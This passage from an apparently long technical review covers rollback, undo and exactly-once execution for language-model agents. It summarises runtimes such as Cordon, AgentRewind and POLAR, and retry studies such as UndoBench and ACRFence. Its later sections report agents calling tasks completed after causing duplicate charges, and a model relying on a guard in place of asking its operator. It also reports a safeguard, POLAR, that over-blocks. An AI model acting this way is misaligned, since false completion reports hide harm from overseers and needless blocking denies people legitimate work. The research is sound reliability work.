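| Each process saves checkpoints separately | No limit | Output not possible |
| All processes save checkpoints together | Last shared checkpoint | Very slow |
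| Each message is saved before it can affect others | Last checkpoint | Fastest |
| Messages are saved later, as in Strom and Yemini's method | Possibly several checkpoints | Slow |

The method that sends output fastest slows down the rest of the work, because a process has to wait for each message to reach storage. All four methods protect the shop only against losing track of what it has done. They would preserve the record of the charge to the wrong Silva but would not correct the mistake.

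### An email store that can return to the past

The methods in Elnozahy and colleagues' survey do not allow a system to roll back past an output. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store that allows this and then deals with the consequences. The operator rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to an earlier snapshot and makes any necessary repairs, such as correcting a spam filter. The system then replays what users have done since the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

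Replay works because a separate program between the users and the server records what users asked for, rather than what the server did in response. If a user deleted a message, the program records the request to delete it. The system can therefore repeat the request even if the operator has since replaced the server's software.

During replay, the system compares what users would see now with what they saw the first time. If the repaired filter removes a message that a user has already seen, the system puts an explanatory note in the mailbox. It ignores newly found messages, since most such differences are improvements. If a user deleted something because of content that has since changed, the system typically cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can decide again.

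Brown and Patterson's system also gives the operator time to fix errors by delaying the final failure notice. When the store cannot deliver an incoming message, it sends the sender a notice that the attempt failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator corrects a wrong setting within that time, the message arrives and the sender never gets a final failure notice. Once the final notice has gone out, the system will not deliver the message even during a replay, because the sender may already have acted on the notice.

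In tests with 10,000 simulated users, a rewind took almost ten minutes. The storage device's built-in restore function took eight seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so the operator could not have reversed the restore. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic, so half an hour of email took roughly 23 minutes to replay. The tests measured speed and storage, but not whether operators recovered from mistakes more successfully.

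Brown and Patterson did not try to recall email already sent over the internet. For the shop, a system like theirs could restore the wrong customer's invoice, keep the 50-dollar delivery fee and recalculate the report. It would still need to refund the charge and explain the email. The table compares this approach with the other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Invoice | Card and email | What the reporting program may have read |
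|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction, mistake found before commit | Back to 900 dollars | No charge, no email | 900 dollars |
| Transaction, mistake found after commit | New transaction needed | Refund and correction needed | 1,200 dollars |
| Saga | Compensating action restores 900 dollars | Refund and correction | 1,200 dollars, even before the task was finished |
| Rollback to a checkpoint that includes the database | Back to 900 dollars | Charge and email remain, perhaps with no record of them | 1,200 dollars, unless the report rolls back too |
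| Rewind, repair and replay | Back to 900 dollars, with later changes kept | Refund and explanation | 1,200 dollars, until replay recalculates the report |

### What an agent believes and what it has changed

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply these ideas to agents based on language models. They ask what an agent can do if its user changes the instructions halfway through a task, and divide the agent's state into two layers. Its epistemic state consists of its context, beliefs and accumulated information, and software can always roll this back by cutting off the end of the context. Its world state consists of the changes it has made to its surroundings, and these are only partly reversible.

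The agent can make mistakes when the shop rolls back one layer without the other. If the shop rolls the conversation back to before the charge, the agent has no record of the charge and may charge the card again. Experimenters have since measured this kind of fault. If the shop restores the invoice but not the conversation, the agent may continue as if the invoice were still for 1,200 dollars.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes according to their effect on the world state.

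| Class | Definition | Examples from the paper | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Leaves the world state as it was | Reading a file, querying a database | Looking up a customer |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which one can delete | Changing the invoice, if nobody has used the new figure |
| Compensatable | No exact undo, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Charging the card, then refunding it |
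| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup | Charging the card, if a refund is no longer possible |

The paper's term for actions without effect is "idempotent", which can be misleading because programmers normally use that word for an action that has the same result whether it runs once or several times. Deleting a file is idempotent in this usual sense, but the file is still gone. Idempotency keys take their name from the usual sense.

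The paper's central conclusion is that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has taken a compensatable action that conflicts with the new instructions, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully carry out the new instructions. This follows directly from the definitions, so the proof is short. The conclusion is useful in practice because it directs attention to the agent's tools. A better model cannot unsend an email, but a programmer can add a cancellation function or move the email to the end of the task. Experimental runtimes for agents build on similar ideas.

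Zhai and colleagues also prove that an agent should roll back to just before the earliest compensatable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, provided that going further back never takes less work. For example, if a customer asks to pay by bank transfer after the agent has charged the card and sent the receipt, the agent should keep the corrected invoice and undo only what came afterwards. In tests with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this rule gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. However, the tests used simulated tools that were already labeled by class, so they do not show whether a company could label its real tools correctly.

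The paper measures how reversible a task is by the share of available tools that either have no effect or are exactly reversible. This share reflects what an agent can do, but gives little information about how often it does it. If the shop's agent can look up customers, look up invoices, change invoices, charge cards and send emails, the share is three in five, or 0.6. The paper infers that at least 40 of every 100 actions can be expected to carry unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent used every tool equally often, but an agent that makes 98 lookups, charges one card and sends one email has taken only two such actions.

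Whether an action can be undone also depends on when someone tries to undo it. The shop can recover a deleted file while a backup exists, but not after it overwrites the backup. It can delete an email from its outbox before the email is sent, but afterwards it can only send a correction.

### How long undo stays possible

Taken together, these results imply a condition about time. It is an inference from the papers, none of which puts it in this form. Start the clock when the error happens, and let

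- *D* be the time until somebody or some program detects the error,
- *R* be the time it then takes to restore the earlier state,
- *E* be the time until the effect leaves the system, and
- *C* be the time until the last clean saved copy expires.

A clean undo is possible only if

*D* + *R* < min(*E*, *C*),

where min(*E*, *C*) is whichever of the two comes first. This is the reversal window, the time during which an effect can still be withdrawn or restored. An effect leaves the system when it reaches a person, company or program that the operator cannot roll back. The wrong figure in the shop's report has not left as long as the shop can rerun the report, but it has left once the total has gone to the tax office.

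Brown and Patterson's email store waits four hours before sending a final failure notice. If a rewind takes ten minutes and the repair takes 20, the operator has about three and a half hours to notice that the settings are wrong. When the shop's agent charges a card immediately, *E* is zero, so even an instant restore comes too late and only compensation is left. If the shop holds charges and emails for 15 minutes and can restore its records in five, somebody has to notice the wrong Silva within ten minutes.

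Copies saved before an error can be gone by the time somebody notices it, even when nothing has left the shop. The pricing error in the earlier example went unnoticed for ten days. If the shop keeps backups for only seven days, every remaining backup contains the error. The window can be much shorter for agents that save their checkpoints together, because each agent needs only its latest checkpoint to recover from a crash. If they save every 15 minutes, an error at 9:10 that somebody notices at 9:20 is already in the 9:15 checkpoint, which has replaced the clean one. The condition is a little too strict about copies, because it is enough to set a clean copy aside before it expires and finish restoring later.

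Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because the copy may be incomplete or the restore may fail. The domino effect can also force agents back to a much older checkpoint than planned, which lengthens *R* and may require a copy they no longer have.

The shop can extend *C* fairly cheaply by paying for more storage. Extending *E* makes customers wait for their receipts, much as a lock makes other programs wait for an invoice. Detection is probably the hardest part to improve, because the agent's mistake with the two Silvas produced no error message. Late detection also does more harm when the agent is fast. An agent that acts every five seconds takes another 120 actions during a ten-minute delay, and any of them may send something out of the shop.

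Any time left in the window after detection and restoration is slack in Perrow's sense. The programmers can use it to investigate, or to try a second repair if the first fails. The amount of slack differs between effects, even within a single task. The shop may have a week to correct the invoice, 15 minutes to stop an email it is holding back, and no time to stop a charge it has already sent.

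## Experiments with staging, snapshots and transactional runtimes

Since 2024, researchers have been adapting database recovery methods to AI agents. They build these methods into the runtime, the software that sits between a language model and its tools and carries out the actions the model chooses. Because every action passes through the runtime, it can copy a file before the agent changes it or hold back an email until it has been checked.

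### Checking results instead of plans

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people should usually check what an agent has done, not what it proposes to do. Few users can tell whether code is right by reading it, but many can tell from its result. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, and conceded that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Checking afterwards is safe only if the user can undo a bad result or has limited the damage beforehand, so their runtime, also called GoEx, offers ways to do both.

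GoEx can undo a database change in two ways. It can have the language model write a command that reverses the change. This lets other users keep working, but the command may be wrong. Or it can leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a correct reversal but can make other users wait, as Gray's locks did.

GoEx tests a reversing command by having the model write a miniature version of the database, then running the change and its reversal there. The same model writes the action, the undo and the test data, so a mistake about how invoices relate to payments may appear in all three.

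For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx limits which accounts the agent can reach. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to the user's bank, but the message can still go to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues published GoEx as working software but did not measure how often its undo succeeded.

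### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to after the agent has done its work but before any of it takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. A check that examines one command at a time cannot detect this connection.

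Their runtime, Cordon, handles such a task in five steps.

1. It intercepts each tool call and records which task the call belongs to.
2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, while the real files stay as they were.
3. It puts outward actions, such as messages and network requests, in an outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content drew on, and an idempotency key.
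4. It checks the file changes, the waiting actions and the connections between them against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
5. If everything passes, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both, or asks a person to approve a particular action.

Gray had proposed postponing real actions until a database transaction commits. Cordon does the same for a task that may involve dozens of tools.

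The researchers built 45 workflows in coding, customer support, office work and three other fields, each with a harmful action in it, such as sending out a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. When an agent ran without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. The researchers' simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14 of the actions, missed 26 and noticed five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45.

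This comparison shows that checks on single steps leave a gap, but not how often real agents encounter it, because the researchers designed the workflows around that gap. Every workflow also contained something harmful, so a runtime that refused every task would have scored 45 out of 45 too. Results on ordinary tasks show that Cordon does not simply refuse everything. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 87.5 percent of the time without Cordon and 90 percent with it, a difference within measurement error. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100 percent both with and without Cordon.

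Cordon can stop only what its rules describe. In the tests, the rules covered cases such as a secret being sent to an unapproved destination or a deletion that exceeded a set number of files. The online shop's agent breaks no such rule when it charges the wrong Silva, because it has permission to charge customers, the request contains no secret, and only one card is involved. Cordon would hold the charge in its outbox, find no violation and release it, unless the shop required a person to approve every charge. After the release, Cordon cannot take the charge back, but its record helps the shop arrange a refund.

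#### What the check costs

Average task times in the 45 workflows depended on how the approval requests were answered.

| How the task ran | Average time | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Cordon, a mixture | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took 25 to 28 percent less time with Cordon than without it, mostly because Cordon stopped harmful runs early. Harmless tasks offer no such saving. Cordon's own checking and record-keeping took up 22 to 23 percent of the running time. If they took up the same share of a harmless task's running time, that task would take nearly 30 percent longer with Cordon. This is an estimate, because the benchmark comparison measured only correctness, not speed.

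Chen and colleagues tested rollback separately with five scripted failures, each run three times. They compared Cordon with ordinary Git commands.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time including the failed step and a check afterwards | Median number of leftover differences | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 milliseconds | 179 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
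| Git reset and clean | 21.74 milliseconds | 111 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon rolled back fastest, but its whole sequence took longer because it does most of its work before anything fails. A programmer would not notice either difference. The more important result is that Cordon left none of the agent's changes behind. Git restore ignored untracked files, and even the more thorough Git commands did not restore a changed file permission. A team that relies on Git alone may think it has undone all of an agent's work when it has undone only part.

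### Undoing a failed repair

An agent that repairs a live online service cannot keep all its work in a shadow copy, because the fault is in the running system. STRATUS, a group of agents for operating cloud services, changes the running system and reverses the change if it does not help. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each and keeps a stack of its actions. A single severity score for the problem determines whether a transaction stands. If it does not, an "Undo Agent" reverses the actions and STRATUS can try another repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability, likens this rule to the rollback mechanisms of ordinary cloud software.

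Suppose the shop's checkout fails for 30 percent of customers. The agent restarts a server, and the share rises to 50 percent. STRATUS reverses the restart because the severity score has gone up, without anyone having to predict that it would be a mistake. Checking the score therefore solves detection, the hardest part of meeting a reversal window, for any harm that the score measures. If the agent instead gets the checkout working by switching off the nightly backups to free up disk space, the score improves and STRATUS keeps the change. Some customers will also have gone elsewhere before STRATUS reverses the bad restart.

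### Planning the compensation in advance

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives each step of an agent's task a compensating action before the task begins, as in a saga. In the paper's example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne needs five bookings. If the third, a train, fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight, though the hotel and the airline still set any cancellation fees. The system keeps confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the language model's conversation because a model may fail to retain them during a long task.

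Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models working alone on four scheduling puzzles, which involved no real bookings. In one puzzle, friends have to reach a wedding by 3:00 p.m., and at 1:00 an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver named Pat leave for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids such contradictions by logging completed actions in a record that later plans cannot change.

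The authors report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although GPT-o1 also found a schedule that got everyone there on time. They support their conclusions with worked examples and a table of ratings such as "Full" and "Guaranteed", but give no success rates or running costs. "Compensation" in these puzzles meant revising a timetable, so the results are better evidence for keeping a reliable record of an agent's actions than for an agent's ability to reverse a real action, such as booking a hotel room.

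In a later, larger test, Kang and colleagues gave six language models an adapted version of SagaLLM's register of compensating actions. The models handled simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and each attempted 150 runs per business. Compared with the same models without any safeguard, average scores rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in 11. The four weaker models all did better on the airline tasks. The two stronger ones did worse for all three businesses, and one of them fell from 0.455 to 0.211 on the shop's tasks. Several of the other differences are too small to mean much. Kang and colleagues caution that their adaptation is not a faithful copy of SagaLLM and that the scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm.

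Their own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. People who know the business first list each tool's reversing action and how much of the effect it recovers. POLAR then gives every step *u* of a possible undo sequence *π* a score *φ*(*u*) between 0 and 1, and rates the sequence by its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*).

POLAR refuses anything that scores below 0.80. If the shop's agent proposed the whole invoice task at once, changing the invoice might score 1, charging the card 0.7 because refunds carry a fee, and emailing the receipt 0, so the whole task would score 0. POLAR would stop the agent from sending the receipt whether it was addressed to the right Silva or the wrong one.

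POLAR raised average scores in eight of the 18 combinations, again mostly with weaker models, and often lowered them for stronger models and on the shop's tasks. Too much blocking is a plausible reason for the drops, but the experiment does not separate it from other causes. A rule that an agent may do only what it can undo would forbid much of what a business wants from an agent.

### Restoring the agent together with its files

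Zhai and colleagues distinguish between what an agent believes and what it has changed, which suggests that a rollback should restore both. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentRewind*. Their runtime saves the agent's conversation and working files each time the language model is about to make a decision. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what went wrong. The runtime restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note, so the agent has a warning when it tries again.

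The researchers built 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements that depend on each other. When an agent submitted its work, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement. A run ended when the agent completed the task or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed, along with results from the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers created.

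| After a failed check, the agent... | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues from where it is | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| starts over with notes on its failures | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| continues, while another model vets every action | 34.1 | 36.2 | Not tested |
| can rewind to a checkpoint it chooses | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

Rewinding gave the best result in every column, although with the smaller model its advantage over restarting was not statistically significant. With GPT-5.4, vetting each action in advance cut the success rate almost in half. That partly reflects the limits of the small model that did the vetting, but it also shows why recovery is attractive. A wrongly blocked action can stop the work, whereas an unnecessary rewind only means repeating some of it.

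One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and catalog a set of images that included six deliberately damaged test files, which it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalog program overwrite all six with valid images. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the damaged files exactly and met nine of the task's ten requirements. An agent that started over got the original files back but lost its finished repairs each time, and met only eight requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalog program. It kept the repairs, recovered the six files, corrected the setting and met all ten requirements.

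Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the 82 tasks with GPT-5.4. The agent succeeded on 87.8 percent of tasks with full rewinding and 62.2 percent with no rewinding. Success was 65.9 percent when they restored the files but not the conversation, 51.2 percent when they left out the note, and 43.9 percent when they restored the conversation but not the files. Two of the three incomplete versions were therefore worse than no rewinding. When only the conversation was restored, the agent knew of its abandoned attempt only from the note, but its files still contained everything that attempt had changed. It did worse than the agent that never rewound, which remembered making its changes.

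The benchmark favors rewinding to some extent. Its tasks are hard partly because they involve routine operations that the tools themselves cannot reverse, such as deleting a column from a database. Every task could also be solved without going back, but rewinding beat simply continuing by 25.6 percentage points on these tasks and by 4.4 on Terminal-Bench. The agent also learned from the checker that something was wrong and roughly what it was, whereas the shop's agent gets no signal that it has picked the wrong Silva. Since the researchers set no limit on time, steps or computing, the scores do not measure how much of each a successful rewind takes.

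#### How fast a restore can be

AgentRewind restores files but not running programs. A running program may hold a file's contents in memory, so after a rollback it can keep using text that no longer exists on disk. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that restores files and running programs to the same moment.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the recorded runs the researchers examined, an average step changed 12.2 percent of a program's memory and about 0.005 percent of its files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and places an empty one on top, so it can go back by switching layers. To save the memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program, from which it can later start a new copy. It saves while the agent waits for the language model to reply, so the agent loses no time.

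The researchers replayed recorded attempts to fix bugs in real software, in which an agent explored several solutions and repeatedly returned to earlier points. DeltaBox took an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore an earlier point, compared with 424.7 for E2B and 643.9 for CubeSandbox, two other sandboxes for agents. Each attempt involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. At E2B's measured speeds, saving and restoring would add roughly 40 seconds to each attempt, while DeltaBox's restores add about a twentieth of a second. Keeping every frozen program would increase DeltaBox's memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so it can limit how many it keeps and delete those that the search can no longer reach.

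These tests measured speed, not whether agents solved more problems. Faster restores should help an agent that tries dozens of solutions to one bug, but saving half a second makes almost no difference to a programmer who needs ten minutes to notice a mistake. A perfect restore also erases whatever the agent learned from its failure. In DeltaBox, the search program records the result of each attempt separately, which serves a similar purpose to AgentRewind's note.

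Neither system can undo effects outside its own boundary. AgentRewind cannot reverse a network request, and some changes to file permissions survive a rewind. After a restore, DeltaBox repeats requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a software package. Dong and colleagues write that a change to a remote database requires the other service to cooperate, or the operator to delay the change or compensate for it.

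### Which kinds of coupling the machinery loosens

Perrow's criteria are useful for comparing these systems because each system loosens a different part of a pipeline. The entries are judgments based on the designs and tests above.

| Mechanism | What it loosens | What stays tight |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow copy and outbox (Cordon) | Slack, and time before an action takes effect | The order of work: nothing leaves until the check is finished |
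| Undo and retry (STRATUS) | Slack and choice of method, since a failed repair makes way for another | Time, since customers keep using the faulty service |
| Planned compensation (SagaLLM) | Slack, if other companies accept cancellations | Substitutes, since somebody has to plan each one |
| Rewinding (AgentRewind) | Slack and order, since the agent chooses where to resume | Anything outside its working files |
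| Fast snapshots (DeltaBox) | Slack, since a failed attempt costs very little | Anything outside the sandbox |

Cordon's outbox holds the shop's charge until the task has passed its check. The test tasks took about half a minute on average, so a charge would typically wait for some seconds. That is long enough for a program to look for leaked secrets, but a person has little chance of spotting the wrong Silva in that time. The shop could hold every charge for longer, but the agent would then have to finish the task without knowing whether the bank had declined the card.

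An outbox can also tie together steps that used to be independent. When Cordon rejects a task, it discards all of the task's file changes and waiting messages. If an agent updates 200 product descriptions and then tries to send out a password, the shop loses all 200 updates. Smaller tasks would limit the loss, but a check on a smaller task covers fewer of the connections that Cordon was built to detect.

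All these buffers are planned, which Perrow associated with tight coupling. AgentRewind comes closest to the improvised recovery he associated with loose coupling, because nobody decides in advance which checkpoint the agent will return to or what it will try next. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed on the same requirement five times and gave each a second chance from that state. Agents that could only carry on rescued four of the runs, while agents that could also rewind rescued 15. This is evidence that undo helps agents recover in ways nobody planned, though 35 of the runs still failed even with rewinding.

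The added software can have faults of its own. Cordon's prototype has about 14,400 lines of handwritten code, and every tool call passes through it. If Cordon crashes while a command is running, it cannot determine how much of the command ran, and a person has to review the task. If it crashes while sending a message, it will not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed, so someone may have to find out whether the message arrived.

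## Experiments in which retry and restore cause new faults

When a request gets no reply, an agent cannot tell whether the server carried it out. Suppose the online shop's agent asks the card company to charge a customer $1,200. The card company makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives (a lost acknowledgement), so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent repeats the request, the customer pays $2,400. But the agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived, and in that case giving up would leave the shop unpaid.

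Retrying is a standard response to a timeout. It is harmless when the request only reads data, but if the request changes something, retrying can do more damage than the original fault.

### Retries after a lost acknowledgement

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from this fault. The agents used simulated business services for tasks such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer or paging a technician. Each trial consisted of two runs from the same starting conditions. One run went normally, and in the other the server made a change but its reply never reached the agent. Comparing the two helps distinguish poor recovery from an inability to do the task at all.

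The main study covered 12 tasks, two language models, two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, with 20 repetitions of each combination, or 2,880 pairs in all. Without a fault, agents succeeded in 83.54 percent of runs. When the reply was lost, only 46.72 percent of the agents that could do the task finished it with every effect happening exactly once.

| Recovery method | Recovered, among runs that could do the task | Trials with duplicate effects |
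|---|---|---|
| Naive retry: repeat a failed call up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of changes | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the server had acted on it, so this method mostly fell back on retrying. Idempotency keys are meant for this fault, so they should have worked much better. The results for individual tasks show why the average gain was so small.

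| What the server does with a repeated request | Task | Recovered with naive retry | Recovered with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the key | Subscription renewal | 40% | 100% |
| Recognizes the key | Wire transfer | 65% | 100% |
| Recognizes the key | Notices to several systems | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects the repeat or ends up in the same state | Service switchover, release tag | 100% | 100% |
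| Rejects the repeat | Database restructuring | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Ignores the key and acts again | Contract renewal, dividend payment, technician callout, file copy, ticket escalation | 0% | 0% |

On the twelfth task, a file swap, the agents failed even without a fault.

The agents' software attached a key to every request that changed something, but a key prevents duplicates only if the server stores it and checks later requests against it. The servers in both payment tasks did this, so keys eliminated duplicates there. On the five tasks in the last row, the servers ignored the keys, and all 400 trials with keys produced duplicates.

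Three of the tasks had some protection against retries, though nobody had added it for that purpose. For example, Git rejected a second tag with the same name, and the database rejected a command to create a table that already existed. These protections come close to the fortuitous buffers that Perrow associated with loose coupling. But an agent's operator can hardly rely on them, because they depend on how each server happens to handle a repeated request.

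The 53.33 percent figure therefore partly reflects which servers the researchers chose. A benchmark with more payment servers that recognize keys would have shown a bigger benefit from keys. The overall gain from keys was also not statistically significant, with only 12 tasks.

The two models in the main study, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, were small and old by 2026 standards. Sah and colleagues ran another 2,880 pairs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Without a fault, these models succeeded in 79.20 percent of runs. Under naive retry, they recovered in only 21.48 percent of the cases where they could do the task, and 58.44 percent of trials had duplicate effects.

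The researchers then made all 12 servers recognize keys, which helped far more than changing the models had. Recovery with the newer models rose to 97.24 percent, and none of the 960 trials had a duplicate effect. The 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies.

### Faults at other moments

A lost acknowledgement happens after the server has made its change, but Sah and colleagues also interrupted requests at two earlier points. On the four tasks that they could interrupt at all three points, the newer models recovered in the following percentages of cases.

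| When the failure happened | Naive retry | Retry with a key | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.17 | 77.42 | 76.92 |
| Halfway through the change | 0 | 0 | 25.89 |
| After the change, before the reply | 43.13 | 45.98 | 75.00 |

If an action fails before changing anything, a plain retry works as well as any other method. If it fails after the change, checking for the change before retrying prevents many duplicates. Failures partway through are the hardest to handle. Checking helped in only one of the four tasks, in which the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another, an interrupted Git command left a lock file that made later commands fail. In a third, the storage service's status check did not show a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.

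An atomic transaction would have discarded the partial work in all four cases, but no single transaction covered all the steps in these tasks. A retry only repeats a step, so something first had to repair what the interrupted step had left behind.

### Requests that are still on their way

Naive retry is a fixed rule in the software around the model. A capable model that is free to choose may do better by first checking whether the charge went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs with nine recent models on six simulated services. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying.

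Both studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. It produced duplicates in 65.62 percent of Sah and colleagues' trials under naive retry, but in 14 percent of Li's runs with faults that a check could have resolved. The tasks and servers differed, so the comparison is rough. Li also tested automatic retries below the model, a common default in software libraries, where the software repeats the request before anything reaches the model. These retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent.

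Li's instructions ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the rate of duplicate actions after faults that a check could have resolved rose from 12 to 22 percent across six models, mostly because the weaker models checked less.

Checking before retrying doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request is only delayed. Suppose the shop's agent sends a charge at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout. At 12:01:00 it looks up the customer's charges, finds nothing and sends the request again. At 12:01:30 the first request goes through, and the customer has paid twice. In Li's tests, the strongest models produced duplicates in 56 percent of such cases. The rate was 74 percent when the network delivered a request twice, in which case the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

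Li proved that better reasoning cannot solve the problem of slow requests. The argument compares two situations that look the same to the agent.

1. In the first, the original request is dead. An agent that always completes the task within some time *T* has to send the request again before *T* is up.
2. In the second, the original request is alive but takes effect only after a delay *δ* that is longer than *T*. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer as in the first situation.
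3. The agent has no information that would let it act differently, so it sends the request again in the second situation too. Both requests then take effect.

The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking. In the tests, when the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking raised success to 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, success reached only 84 percent even with an hour's wait, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. In Perrow's terms, an agent pipeline can have plenty of slack and still fail because nobody knows how long the agent should wait.

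Keys do not have this weakness, because the server ignores the second copy to arrive. When Li let agents attach a key to every change, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key or created a new key for the retry.

Letting the model handle the retry key is risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a timeout, the valid key and sometimes a second, invalid key. The model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under any wording. The study used four simulated tasks and labels that the researchers picked, so it cannot show how often real agents mix up keys. An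 ordinary program can avoid the risk by storing the key and attaching it to every retry, whatever the prompt's wording.

#### When a safeguard makes matters worse

Li's results include an example of what Perrow warned about with add-on safety measures. In one condition, a guard program checked whether an action had already happened before letting the agent repeat it, and the agent was told about this check. The model GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 12 percent of the runs with slow requests when there was no guard, and in 3 percent when there was one. It relied instead on the guard's check, which could not detect slow requests either, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50 to 71 percent.

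Strong models also duplicated fewer actions when a service had no way to look up past actions than when it had a lookup that sometimes lagged. Without a lookup, they usually asked the operator for help and duplicated only 13 percent of actions after a fault. They trusted the lagging lookup and duplicated 31 percent. The guard did help the weakest of the four models Li tested it with, so the result is not a case against guards in general. It does suggest that a safeguard's output should not be presented as conclusive when it is only a partial answer.

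Duplicates are also hard to detect. In 90 percent of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed. A shop that relies on its agents' reports would probably learn about a double charge from the customer, perhaps days later, when much of the time allowed for reversing it has passed.

### A restored agent that writes a new request

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause it to repeat an action even when the server checks for repeated requests. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob.

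1. The software saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the transfer. The bank carries it out.
3. The agent crashes on a later step, and the software restores the checkpoint.
4. The agent now has no record of the transfer or its reference number. It makes up a new number and sends the transfer again.
5. The bank compares the new number with those it has seen, finds no match, and pays Bob another $500.

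The output commit problem explains why the first payment survives the restore. The new fault is that the usual protection against a second payment also fails. That protection depends on the program repeating its request exactly, as an ordinary program usually does when it restarts from saved data. A language model writes the request again from scratch, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change it even at the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable.

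Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The experiment shows that the fault is real and easy to reproduce. It doesn't show how often the fault happens in ordinary use, because the experiment was small and the researchers put the checkpoint at the worst possible moment.

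The same paper surveys 12 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build and run agents. The researchers found at least 45 reports of problems with repeated or leftover effects, and no framework that guaranteed each tool call would take effect exactly once.

| What people reported | Frameworks (number of reports) |
|---|---|
| Tools ran again after a pause, an approval or a resume | LangGraph (at least 8), Claude Code (5) |
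| A step or a whole run happened twice | CrewAI (5), AutoGen (3), OpenHands (1) |
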